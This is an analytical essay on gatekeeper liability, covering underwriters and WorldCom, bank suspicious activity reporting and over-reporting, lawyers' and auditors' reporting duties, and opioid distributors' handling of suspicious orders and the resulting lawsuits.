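Banks may also pay rarely because they screen companies well. Only 2.2% of the companies in Strauss's sample went bankrupt within three years, and 16 companies corrected their accounts for reasons related to fraud. Other findings count against this explanation. Chinese regulators stop companies from giving outsiders the documents that a proper check requires, and lawsuits over Chinese offerings name underwriters more often, yet the underwriters are no more likely to pay. The lawyers Strauss surveyed thought that banks feared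 harm to their client relationships more than damages, but that the banks' own lawyers insisted on a thorough investigation because of the due diligence defence. If so, Section 11 still has some effect through legal advice. Strauss also quotes Donald Langevoort and Hillary Sale, who credit the threat of liability with forcing underwriters to reconsider the office-rental company WeWork's planned share sale, which never went ahead in that form.

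None of this isolates the effect of Cote's ruling. Banks usually have months to prepare for a first-time share sale, but far less time when an established company uses shelf registration, as WorldCom did.

Companies could also have responded by avoiding public offerings. Section 11 does not cover private placements, in which a company sells securities directly to a limited group of investors, usually large institutions. Before the ruling, in December 2000, J.P. Morgan placed $2 billion of WorldCom's debt privately. Strauss's sample includes only companies that went public, so it cannot show how much business, if any, moved to private placements after 2004.

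### Gatekeepers who rely on one another

An auditor, two lead banks, more than a dozen other banks and a law firm worked on WorldCom's bonds, but they did very little independent checking. The other banks said they had relied on the lead banks, which had relied on the auditor, Andersen. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Andrew Tuch argues that gatekeepers on a large deal depend on one another to deter fraud, and that dividing the work among them leaves gaps in the law. Earlier theorists had assumed either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone.

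There was such a gap for the quarterly figures, which included the $771 million. Andersen could inspect WorldCom's books, but Section 11 did not make it liable for its quarterly reviews. The banks could be held liable for the figures but could not inspect the books.

Splitting liability between gatekeepers may not close a gap like this. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion fraud, and an auditor and a bank would each bear half of the loss. Each holds half of the information needed to expose the fraud, and collecting and sharing it would cost each of them $1 million. If both do so, each avoids an expected loss of $5 million. If only one does, it wastes its money, so both may do nothing even though both would gain from cooperating.

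Tuch's remedy is to compel cooperation, which in WorldCom's case might have meant requiring Andersen to go through the quarterly figures with the banks in detail. Without such a requirement, the banks had reasons not to ask. In 2001 a J.P. Morgan banker and a Cravath lawyer noticed that Andersen's comfort letters lacked an assurance it had given the year before. A Salomon banker agreed that the point mattered but advised against being "too vocal" because WorldCom was difficult about such things. Cote thought the wording was probably correct for that type of filing, so asking might have revealed nothing, but the banker held back because he was concerned about WorldCom's reaction.

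Gatekeepers who share one investigation may also share its mistakes, so a duty to cooperate would work best if it required them to pool information but each reach their own conclusion. In later work, Tuch builds on a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers report their suspicions to regulators, who could then combine what the auditor and the banks each know.

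## Should a gatekeeper have to refuse, or to report?

A duty to refuse requires a gatekeeper to withhold its service from a suspected wrongdoer, while a duty to report requires it to tell a superior or an authority what it suspects, whether or not it keeps serving the client. Section 11 gives an underwriter good reason to refuse a suspicious client but does not require it to tell anyone. If a bank had refused to sell WorldCom's bonds in 2001, a rival could have taken its place without learning why.

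Refusing works only if the wrongdoer cannot easily manage without the gatekeeper's service or find it elsewhere. Reporting does not require this leverage. A bank that holds one of a drug dealer's ten accounts cannot stop the dealer by closing it, but it can tell the police what it has seen. The report helps only if the police read it, have the power to act on it and do so in time. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud for years, and the SEC still failed to uncover it before Madoff confessed in December 2008.

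Mistakes also harm different people. A mistaken refusal denies an honest client the service, while a mistaken report, if it stays confidential, mostly wastes an official's time. Some gatekeepers have both duties. American drug distributors, for example, must report suspicious orders and also hold them back. Employees may have either duty, and they also risk being dismissed by their employer for carrying it out.

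### What a quiet refusal leaves undone

Suppose each auditor in a market would spot a certain fraud 80% of the time. A fraudster refused by one auditor can go to another, which doesn't know about the refusal and starts over. The fraudster's chance of being approved is 20% with one auditor, 36% with two, 49% with three and 67% with five. Huang points out that the repeated checks are also mostly wasted, since they seldom find anything the first auditor missed. If the first auditor reported the fraudster to an authority that could stop the sale, the chance would stay at 20%.

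Quiet refusals protect honest clients, who can get a second opinion if one auditor misjudges them. If every auditor knew of the first refusal and treated it as decisive, one mistake could shut an honest company out of the market.

A gatekeeper can also act on its suspicions only to protect itself. In the autumn of 2008 J.P. Morgan, Madoff's main bank, doubted his returns enough to pull most of its own money out of funds that invested with him. It alerted the British authorities but not the American ones, and it left his account open.

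### When penalties rise and detection falls

Huang analyzes how gatekeepers respond when the state changes how it pursues wrongdoers. If the state catches fewer wrongdoers and punishes each one more heavily, their expected penalty can stay the same, but the gatekeeper's risk falls, because the authorities usually discover a gatekeeper's failure by catching the wrongdoer it let through.

Suppose ten wrongdoers use a gatekeeper whose screening would expose a quarter of them. The state catches 40% of wrongdoers and fines each $100,000, then switches to catching 20% and fining each $200,000. A wrongdoer's expected fine is $40,000 under both policies. Each time the state catches a wrongdoer whom the gatekeeper neither refused nor reported, it fines the gatekeeper $50,000. A gatekeeper that doesn't screen therefore expects to pay $200,000 in fines under the first policy and $100,000 under the second.

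| What the gatekeeper saves by screening | State catches 40%, fines $100,000 | State catches 20%, fines $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses those it exposes | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| It reports them, and each wrongdoer hopes to gain $70,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| It reports them, and each wrongdoer hopes to gain $90,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

If screening costs $40,000, a gatekeeper with a duty to refuse stops screening after the change. Unless the law also punishes attempts, the heavier fine on wrongdoers does not help the gatekeeper, because those it turns away have not completed an offence and pay nothing.

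Reporting leads to the heavier fine. A wrongdoer who uses a reporting gatekeeper expects to pay $55,000 under the first policy and $80,000 under the second. Someone who hopes to gain $70,000 will use the gatekeeper under the first policy and avoid it under the second, which removes the gatekeeper's risk. Someone who hopes to gain $90,000 will use it under both, and the gatekeeper has as little reason to screen as one with a duty to refuse. Huang therefore finds the effect on reporting uncertain, and suggests that governments that rely on heavy penalties should prefer a duty to report.

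This advice assumes that every report leads to punishment and that wrongdoers know which gatekeepers report. It also suits some gatekeepers better than others. Many laws penalise a gatekeeper for skipping a required step even if no harm follows, as when a bank fails to verify a customer's identity. Huang notes that such a gatekeeper's incentive to comply doesn't depend on how many wrongdoers the police catch. Much of a bank's duty to report works this way, so the model probably applies less well to banks than to auditors.

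### Banks and suspicious activity reports

American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals split their deposits to stay below this threshold. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file on conduct it considers suspicious. As Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the law leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn a rule and avoid it. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

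The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's latest annual report, gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, about 2.2 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. Both series are rising, but the gap between them is too large to result only from covering different months, so they probably count reports differently.

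A few large institutions write many of the reports. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), ten filers submitted about 45% of that year's total, or nearly 5,800 a day combined.

Investigators use the reports. About 15.4% of the FBI's active investigations in fiscal 2023 had a direct link to suspicious activity or cash reports, according to RegReport's *In '23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to* (2024). The IRS, the American tax authority, takes part in teams that review reports in all 94 federal court districts and that seized $385.4 million in assets over three years. But only 21,927 suspicious activity reports figured in the FBI's work on the main categories of crime, according to RegReport, or roughly one for every 200 that institutions file in a year. Other agencies also read the reports, and an unused report may matter later.

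The worldwide figures are worse. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Licensed detection agents* puts private spending on financial crime controls at more than $200 billion a year and cites estimates that less than 1% of money laundering is detected. Nobody can measure undetected laundering well, and such estimates don't count the criminals whom the controls deter.

### How heavy fines can spoil the reports

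Takáts built the first formal model of this system. A bank knows more about its customers than it can fit in a short form, so investigators learn mainly whether it reported a transaction. The government fines the bank if it fails to report something that prosecutors later prove was laundering, but never fines it for reporting an honest customer. The bank therefore reports whenever

chance of laundering × chance of investigation without a report × fine > cost of reporting.

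Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's screening classifies 90% of transactions correctly. A transaction that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks normal has a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that a report costs $100 and the government investigates 10% of unreported transactions. If the fine for unreported laundering is above $12,000, the bank will report the suspicious-looking transactions, and if it is above $892,000, the bank will report every transaction.

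Between those figures, a million transactions produce 108,000 reports, and one in 12 reports concerns real laundering. Above $892,000, the bank reports all million transactions, and one in 100 reports concerns real laundering, a rate investigators would have known without the bank's help. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". He mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

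The model also implies that fines on banks should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. After a terrorist attack, for example, the government will investigate more transactions on its own initiative, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be fined. If the chance of investigation doubles to 20%, a fine of $446,000 is enough to make the bank report everything. A fine of $600,000, which used to produce useful reports, now produces more than investigators can handle.

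American data up to 2004 fit this account. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks increased their filings by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards, but money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. Takáts inferred that the extra reports had hidden the useful ones, and FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to avoid trouble. Prosecutions could have declined for other reasons, though, such as prosecutors moving to terrorism cases after September 2001.

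Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which a bank that expects no penalty does not screen its customers at all. Inspections may have raised effort at banks that were screening too little. A later Italian study, *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), adds that rules which make reports more accurate can also weaken deterrence.

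FinCEN's penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion, nearly 40 times the 2004 figure. Almost all of the 2025 total came from TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. A policy of lower fines would have to make an exception for banks that don't monitor their transactions.

Takáts proposed three remedies: lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $200 fee would raise the cost of a report to $300, and the bank would then report everything only if the fine reached about $2.7 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since they are meant to make each bank consider how its reports dilute everyone else's.

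### Dropping whole groups of customers

A duty to report can lead gatekeepers to refuse clients. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from the account of a small money-transfer shop. Monitoring the account and writing reports costs $4,000, and there is a 0.1% chance that the bank misses laundering there and pays a $2 million fine, an expected cost of $2,000. The bank expects to lose $1,000 a year on the shop, so it closes the account. It will do the same to every similar shop, even though 999 in 1,000 are honest.

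Banks use the term de-risking for refusing customers to avoid the cost of reporting on them. Huang lists immigrants, self-employed people and residents of areas that banks consider high-risk among those who lose access to banking. A bank saves most by not examining these customers individually, so it may rely on nationality, trade or address. Huang also observes that costly reporting drives gatekeepers to refuse, but a gatekeeper with only a duty to refuse gains nothing by reporting.

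De-risking undermines the main advantage of reporting, that an honest customer who is wrongly reported keeps the service. It also deprives the authorities of information, since a bank cannot watch an account it has closed. Lower fines and cheaper reports would help, but a fee on each report would make risky customers even less profitable. A government that introduced such a fee would probably also need to limit banks' freedom to close accounts.

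### Lawyers

Lawyers have fought duties to report because clients confide in them. The first major clash came in March 1992, when the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, accused the law firm Kaye Scholer of helping Lincoln Savings mislead examiners. Lincoln's collapse in 1989 had cost taxpayers billions. The agency demanded $275 million and froze the firm's assets, and the firm settled for $41 million within a week.

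Kaye Scholer had told the examiners to send their requests to it rather than to Lincoln. The agency argued that the firm had thereby taken on Lincoln's duty to answer them fully. The firm argued that it was defending a client in a dispute and had no duty to help the other side. No court decided the question, because the firm's assets were frozen and it could not afford to wait for a ruling.

After Enron, Congress directed the SEC, in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to set standards for lawyers who practise before it, and the SEC adopted its rule in 2003. A lawyer who finds evidence that a client company is committing a serious violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond properly, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The rule permits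 the lawyer to tell the SEC in some cases but never requires it. ACC Docket's *Avoiding Gatekeeper Liability* describes a similar duty in Canada to report wrongdoing to a higher authority in the organisation.

An American lawyer's duty to report begins only when there is credible evidence strong enough that a competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding that a violation was likely. The duty also depends on someone higher up being honest. At Enron, the chairman already had Sherron Watkins's warning when he called in the law firm Vinson & Elkins, so a report to management would have added nothing, though a report to the independent directors might have helped.

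In November 2002 the SEC had proposed going further. An outside lawyer whose client did not respond properly to a continuing violation would have had to resign, tell the SEC within one business day that the reason was "professional considerations", and disown any filing that seemed misleading. This "noisy withdrawal" would have combined refusal with a brief report that alerted the SEC to a possible problem without revealing the client's secrets. After lawyers objected, the SEC proposed an alternative that would have had the company disclose the resignation, but it never adopted either version.

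Other countries have gone further on money laundering. Tilahun's *Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers* (2020) describes how international standards came to require lawyers to check their clients and report suspicious transactions, and how lawyers' associations have disputed the requirement. The lawyers' strongest argument is that a client who expects to be reported will stop telling the lawyer the truth, leaving the lawyer with nothing to report and no chance to talk the client out of the plan. Sung Hui Kim nevertheless argues in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021) that the case for gatekeeping duties on lawyers is strong, though the studies she reviews give only partial evidence on whether lawyers restrain dishonest managers.

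### Auditors

Auditors have had a duty to report to the SEC since 1995, when Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor that finds a possible illegal act must assess it and make sure the company's managers and audit committee know about it. The auditor must report to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company fails to remedy it, and that failure is serious enough to make the auditor qualify its opinion or resign. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC, even if the auditor resigns.

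Congress's auditors counted about 30 such reports between 1996 and mid-2003, a period that includes the surge in restatements and the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. That is very few, even though many restatements correct honest errors.

Reports may be rare partly because the threat of one works, since a company that expects a report to the SEC has good reason to fix the problem first. But the long chain of conditions is the more likely explanation. Each step requires the auditor to reach a firmer conclusion about a client that pays its fees, and an auditor can avoid the duty by never reaching that conclusion or by leaving first. Section 10A protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports, but not over the audit itself, so an auditor who reports a fraud may still have to explain why it approved last year's accounts.

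### Immunity in return for suspicions

Banks file millions of reports of suspected client misconduct, while auditors file almost none. Gadinis and Mangels, in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (2016), attribute much of the difference to the threshold at which the law holds gatekeepers responsible. Most financial laws punish gatekeepers who knew of a client's fraud or were negligent about it, which gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Money laundering law requires banks to report mere suspicions, so not knowing about the crime is a weaker excuse.

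One proposal would place the same duty on brokers and on gatekeepers in share sales. Suspicions arise early, before the gatekeeper has invested much in the client, and a compliance department can report them without relying on staff whose careers depend on that client. The regulator would keep the source anonymous and could combine reports on the same deal. A gatekeeper that reported would satisfy the new duty without having to refuse the client, and would be immune from lawsuits arising from the information, provided it continued to act in good faith.

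As evidence that firms will cooperate, Gadinis points out that financial institutions, from the largest banks to small community ventures, were already sending the Treasury more than 1.5 million suspicious activity reports a year. But J.P. Morgan did not report Madoff in America, which shows that the duty to report suspicions needs enforcement. Gadinis attributes the bank's hiring of 8,000 compliance staff in 2014 to the $2.6 billion penalty it paid for failing to spot his fraud. Receiving too many reports is less of a concern in share sales than in banking. The roughly 3,800 first-time offerings that Strauss studied span two decades, so the SEC could read every report on such deals even if all the gatekeepers filed one.

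Tuch's objection concerns the immunity. He imagines an underwriter that suspects fraud, tells the regulator and goes on with the sale. If the immunity is read narrowly, it doesn't protect the underwriter from Section 11, so the underwriter must investigate as before and reporting is only an extra burden. The report may even make its position worse, because it proves that the underwriter had seen a red flag and should have investigated harder. If the immunity is read broadly, it covers Section 11 too, and an underwriter that has reported has little reason to investigate further. It could report a vague suspicion about every client and sell whatever it liked, much as Takáts's bank protects itself by reporting everything.

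Tuch still supports the proposal, and a report could reduce liability instead of removing it. Suppose an underwriter that skips a proper investigation has a 5% chance of owing investors $100 million, an expected cost of $5 million, and the investigation costs $1 million. If reporting brought full immunity, the underwriter would have no reason to investigate. If a report only halved the damages, skipping the investigation would still cost $2.5 million on average, so the underwriter would investigate. It would also have some reason to report, in case a court later found its investigation inadequate. But if the investigation cost $3 million, the underwriter would skip it, even though it would still be worth the money to investors.

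## Did drug distributors and pharmacies stop suspect opioid orders?

American drug distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, must report suspicious orders and hold them back. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) were in a strong position to refuse such orders because they together handle about 90% of the country's opioid distribution. A pharmacy that all three turned away would have had few other suppliers.

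### The closed system

Opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and can kill in high doses. The Controlled Substances Act therefore confines them to a closed system to prevent diversion, the passing of legal drugs into illegal use. Manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors sell to pharmacies, and pharmacies supply patients who have a valid prescription. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribing doctors must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to registered buyers. Writing for a federal appeals court in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, Keenan (2025) explains that the DEA cannot watch every registered business closely, so the businesses must also police themselves.

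DEA rules treat an order as suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or very different from the pharmacy's normal pattern. A distributor must run a system that detects such orders, and must report them. According to Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, it can then refuse the order or investigate, and it may ship only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

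Masters, a drug distributor, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle claims that it had ignored suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. It then built a program that held an order if it took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months, or if its frequency or timing was unusual. Staff were supposed to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it, and check the pharmacy's file for warning signs such as queues at odd hours or cars from other states. Instead, they often deleted held orders, reduced them until the program let them through, or accepted whatever explanation the pharmacy gave.

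An administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if the company concluded that diversion was likely. The head of the DEA disagreed, because a suspicion can rest on slight evidence, and revoked the company's registration. The appeals court upheld the decision. Distributors must therefore report orders on much weaker evidence than the lawyers and auditors whose duties begin only when they are nearly certain of misconduct.

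A prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a doctor wrote it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. DEA rules make the doctor mainly responsible for this but give the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility", so a pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription also breaks the law. Pharmacists see the patient, the dose and the doctor's name, while distributors see mainly bulk orders.

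### What reached Kermit

In 2006, a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, ranked 22nd in the United States for the number of hydrocodone pills it received, according to PBS. The next year, McKesson alone sent a Kermit pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, according to a congressional investigation reported by VOA. That is about 3.5 million pills a year, enough to give four a day to about 2,400 patients, six times the town's population.

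The pharmacy also served people from outside Kermit, but according to VOA, the shipments were 36 times a monthly threshold, which implies a threshold of about 8,000 pills. In 2008 a smaller distributor, Miami-Luken, supplied 5,624 pills for every resident, according to KALW (2018). Another, H.D. Smith, sent 39,000 hydrocodone pills to two pharmacies in the area over two days in 2007.

Distributors sent West Virginia about 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills from 2007 to 2012, roughly 72 a year for every resident. DEA shipment records show about 76 billion of these pills sold nationally from 2006 to 2012, or about 35 a person a year. In her *Opening Statement* (2018) at a congressional hearing, Representative Diana DeGette cited the West Virginia total and said that 1,728 people in the state had died of overdoses of the two drugs over six years.

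A high average does not prove that any particular order was illegitimate, because West Virginia has many injured and older workers and doctors everywhere were prescribing more. In Kermit, however, no plausible number of local patients could have used the pills.

### How few orders the distributors reported

The three large distributors set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and held orders that reached it. From 2007 to 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over the limit at one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them (about 2%) to the DEA. Keenan adds that Cardinal reported only a handful of orders a year and McKesson reported almost none in 2008 and 2009.

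The limits were generous. AmerisourceBergen set them at three times a pharmacy's average monthly orders over the previous four months. Cardinal set them at four times the average for pharmacies of similar size. A limit based on a pharmacy's own past orders can rise as it orders more. If a pharmacy has been buying 10,000 pills a month and the distributor recalculates the limit every month, the pharmacy can order just under the limit each time and buy nearly 30,000 pills in the fifth month, 45,000 in the sixth and 117,000 in the eighth without triggering a review. A pharmacy that has always ordered far too much doesn't need to do this, because its limit is already based on those excessive orders.

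Cardinal's method avoids that problem because one pharmacy's orders barely affect its group's average. But the average rises if many pharmacies in the group are overselling, and where diversion was common in West Virginia, many of the obvious comparison pharmacies were probably suspect too.

Masters, by contrast, held many orders because its program caught any increase over a six-month high. The company failed afterwards, when staff had to decide what to do with those orders.

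### Why the distributors kept shipping

Distributors earn money by volume, so stopping a suspicious order meant losing a sale and possibly the customer. Eyre reported that Miami-Luken sold the Kermit pharmacy more than $3 million of drugs a year for six consecutive years. Congress asked for personnel records on the company's former top executive, who had lost the job of flagging suspect orders. The South Carolina Attorney General's *State of South Carolina vs. McKesson Cardinal Health AmerisourceBergen* (2019), a complaint against the three large distributors, alleged that their financial incentives discouraged them from reporting or refusing orders. Concern for their reputation did little to offset these incentives, because pharmacies had no reason to avoid a lenient wholesaler.

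Distributors could avoid having to report or refuse a pharmacy's next order by raising its limit, because the order would then no longer count as suspicious. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that were near their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones before the company had to report "a bunch of orders". The company also adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's "primary business". Less than a year later, the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying opioids. Some McKesson employees described increases there as "almost automatic", though the company tightened its procedures by 2013. No DEA regulation explicitly banned raising a limit.

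A pharmacy could also buy from several distributors. The Kermit pharmacy bought from at least McKesson and Miami-Luken, and a pharmacy with an 8,000-pill limit at each of three distributors could buy 24,000 pills without exceeding any limit. Each distributor compared orders mainly with its own sales. Only the DEA could add up the shipments, because it kept a database of them, but Becker's Hospital Review's *DEA failed to curb opioid distribution in West Virginia, Congress says* reports the committee's finding that the agency did not use the database properly. The DEA had also seen the large distributors' monitoring programs and had not objected to their design.

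Fines were small for companies of this size. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over similar failures. Each payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, which was about $100 billion in 2008 and almost $200 billion in 2017. The fines were modest even though wholesalers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. The 2017 agreement also suspended controlled-drug sales from several McKesson warehouses, which may have mattered more than the money. McKesson reported almost no suspicious orders in 2008 and 2009, which suggests that the first fine changed little.

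Taking away a registration is a much heavier threat, but it is slow. Nearly nine years passed between the DEA's first charges against Masters in October 2008 and the court's ruling in June 2017. The DEA can suspend a registration at once if it finds an imminent danger to the public. In 2016 Congress narrowed this power in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which requires a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious harm or drug abuse. That is hard to show against a distributor, because a pharmacist and usually a doctor stand between its warehouse and any victim. Kermit and most of the shipments described here came years before the act, so it can't explain them and at most made a late response harder.

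### Doctors, pharmacists and divided information

The distributors' main defence is that they did not create the demand, since they filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors. This is partly right, because doctors began to treat pain more aggressively in the 1990s, and Keenan accepts that good-faith prescribing was a major cause of the rise in supply.

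In Cabell County, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for more than 40% of the opioid pills prescribed in a given year. Deleno Webb prescribed over 14 million pills from 1997 to 2017, and Philip Fisher more than 10 million from 1997 to 2012. Both eventually lost their licences for excessive prescribing. Webb averaged about 1,800 pills a day, enough for some 460 patients taking four each. A large pain practice might have that many patients, so a pharmacist could not have concluded from the number alone that the prescriptions were improper.

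The pharmacists were better placed to find out, since they could see who came in and what each person received. But the distributors had access to dispensing data that could have identified unusual prescribers, and one pharmacy emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of doctors, including Webb and Fisher, who often prescribed "troublesome" drugs. As with the banks and the auditor at WorldCom, each party could say that someone else had the information or the responsibility, but in this case the law had given every one of them a duty.

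### The lawsuits

The Controlled Substances Act leaves enforcement to the government and gives victims no right to sue. Cities and counties therefore turned to public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health. A court can order the defendant to repair the damage, a remedy called abatement. Huntington and Cabell County asked for a $2.5 billion programme of prevention and treatment.

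Most of the money came from settlements, and plaintiffs who went to trial have done much worse. In 2021 the three distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to states and local governments. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart later made national agreements worth more than $13 billion in total. A lawyer for two Ohio counties put the total from drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies at nearly $60 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*.

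| Case | Result at trial | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huntington and Cabell County against the three distributors | Distributors won in 2022 | Distributors won again in November 2026 after an appeal; the plaintiffs plan to appeal |
| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio, against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | $650 million for the counties | An appeals court vacated the judgment in January 2025 |
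| Baltimore against McKesson and Cencora | $266 million for the city, which the judge cut to $153 million | Maryland's highest court vacated the judgment in April 2026 |

The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability law barred the counties' nuisance claims (Smyth, 2024), and the Sixth Circuit then set aside the judgment and injunction (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, 2025). Oklahoma's highest court had already rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021. In Maryland, a ruling in another opioid case had sharply limited nuisance claims. Andre Davis, a former Baltimore city solicitor, told The Spokesman-Review that the ruling also treated federal law as overriding such claims (*Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore's $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back*). He expected Baltimore's case to end, though the city keeps what other companies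 paid to settle. None of these courts cleared the companies of ignoring suspicious orders; they ruled that nuisance was the wrong kind of lawsuit.

In Huntington's case, Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022, holding that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover drug sales and that the companies only had to avoid pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected both points in October 2025. It held that distributors must examine each order, because much of the damage is done by the time a pharmacy has become part of the illegal trade. The court sent the case back to Faber to apply the correct standard.

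On 18 November 2026 the judge again ruled for the distributors, in a 243-page decision. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" drove the volume. He found no competent evidence that illegal prescriptions had brought the pills in, and asked how it could be unreasonable to fill bulk orders for prescriptions that doctors had written in good faith. *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal* (Varona, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs had failed to prove diversion while the drugs were under the distributors' control.

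That last ground would protect almost any distributor, since diversion usually happens after a pharmacy has received the pills. It also fits badly with the Fourth Circuit's view that distributors should spot trouble early, so it will probably be central to an appeal. Faber's point about good faith is harder to answer. If most of the orders the companies should have stopped went to real patients, blocking them would have prevented little diversion and left people in pain.

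Investors who sue underwriters under Section 11 don't have to show what a careful bank would have discovered, but Huntington has to show that distributors' failures to report and refuse suspect orders led to addiction across a whole community, even though pharmacists, doctors and users also made their own choices. A distributor can breach its regulatory duty hundreds of times and still win the lawsuit if the plaintiff can't prove causation.

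Regulators avoid that problem because they can punish the breach itself. Walgreens agreed in 2025 to pay up to $350 million to settle federal claims that it had filled unlawful prescriptions. But courts also limit regulators. The Fifth Circuit (2026) overturned the DEA's decision to strip a Louisiana pharmacy, Neumann's, of its registration because the agency had effectively rewritten its own regulations while claiming to apply them. Cities are also looking for defendants elsewhere in the supply chain, but in October the Sixth Circuit blocked hundreds of new cases against pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers (Overley, 2026, *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs*).

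### When distributors block lawful supplies

The 2021 settlement also requires the three distributors to block suspicious orders as well as report them, keep sales staff out of those decisions, and send data to a shared clearinghouse that tracks each pharmacy's purchases from all three. They may not warn a pharmacy that it is approaching its limit or suggest that it ask for a higher one. These terms closely address the failures in West Virginia, but they also make distributors more likely to block lawful orders.

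An AmerisourceBergen spokesperson told The Record, in a statement carried by Legal Newsline, that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying necessary medicines and preventing diversion. Since the settlement, refusing a suspect order has been the safer choice, because a distributor that blocks a legitimate order loses a small profit, while one that ships a bad order risks breaching the settlement and losing its registration.

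Limits based on past orders are especially hard on pharmacies that take on new patients. For example, doctors use the opioid buprenorphine to treat addiction because it reduces cravings and the risk of a fatal overdose, but it is also a controlled drug. If a pharmacy supplies 50 patients with two tablets a day, or 3,000 a month, and a new clinic sends it 100 more on the same dose, its orders rise to 9,000. That is three times the old average, so even AmerisourceBergen's former formula would have held the orders. The Kermit pharmacy could have passed the same test by ordering the same excessive quantity every month.

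In December 2022 Congress tried to produce this kind of growth by abolishing the special permission that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. Any system that treats change as a warning sign would flag a pharmacy that responded by taking more patients.

In March 2023 the *New York Times* reported that the settlement's limits were making it hard for pharmacists to get drugs for anxiety and attention disorders, such as Xanax and Adderall. Pharmacists and addiction doctors have described similar problems with buprenorphine. These accounts establish that lawful orders were blocked, but not how many patients went without their medication. Adderall was also in short supply from late 2022 for other reasons, including manufacturing delays and rising demand, so some of those patients would have had trouble getting it anyway.

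Access was already a problem before the settlement. In a 2021 study, Neda Kazerouni and colleagues telephoned pharmacies in counties with many overdose deaths and found that about one in five would not dispense buprenorphine. Some of those pharmacies may have feared the DEA or their distributor's limits, and others may not have wanted customers with addictions. The study cannot be used to measure how many refusals the new rules added, because it predates them.

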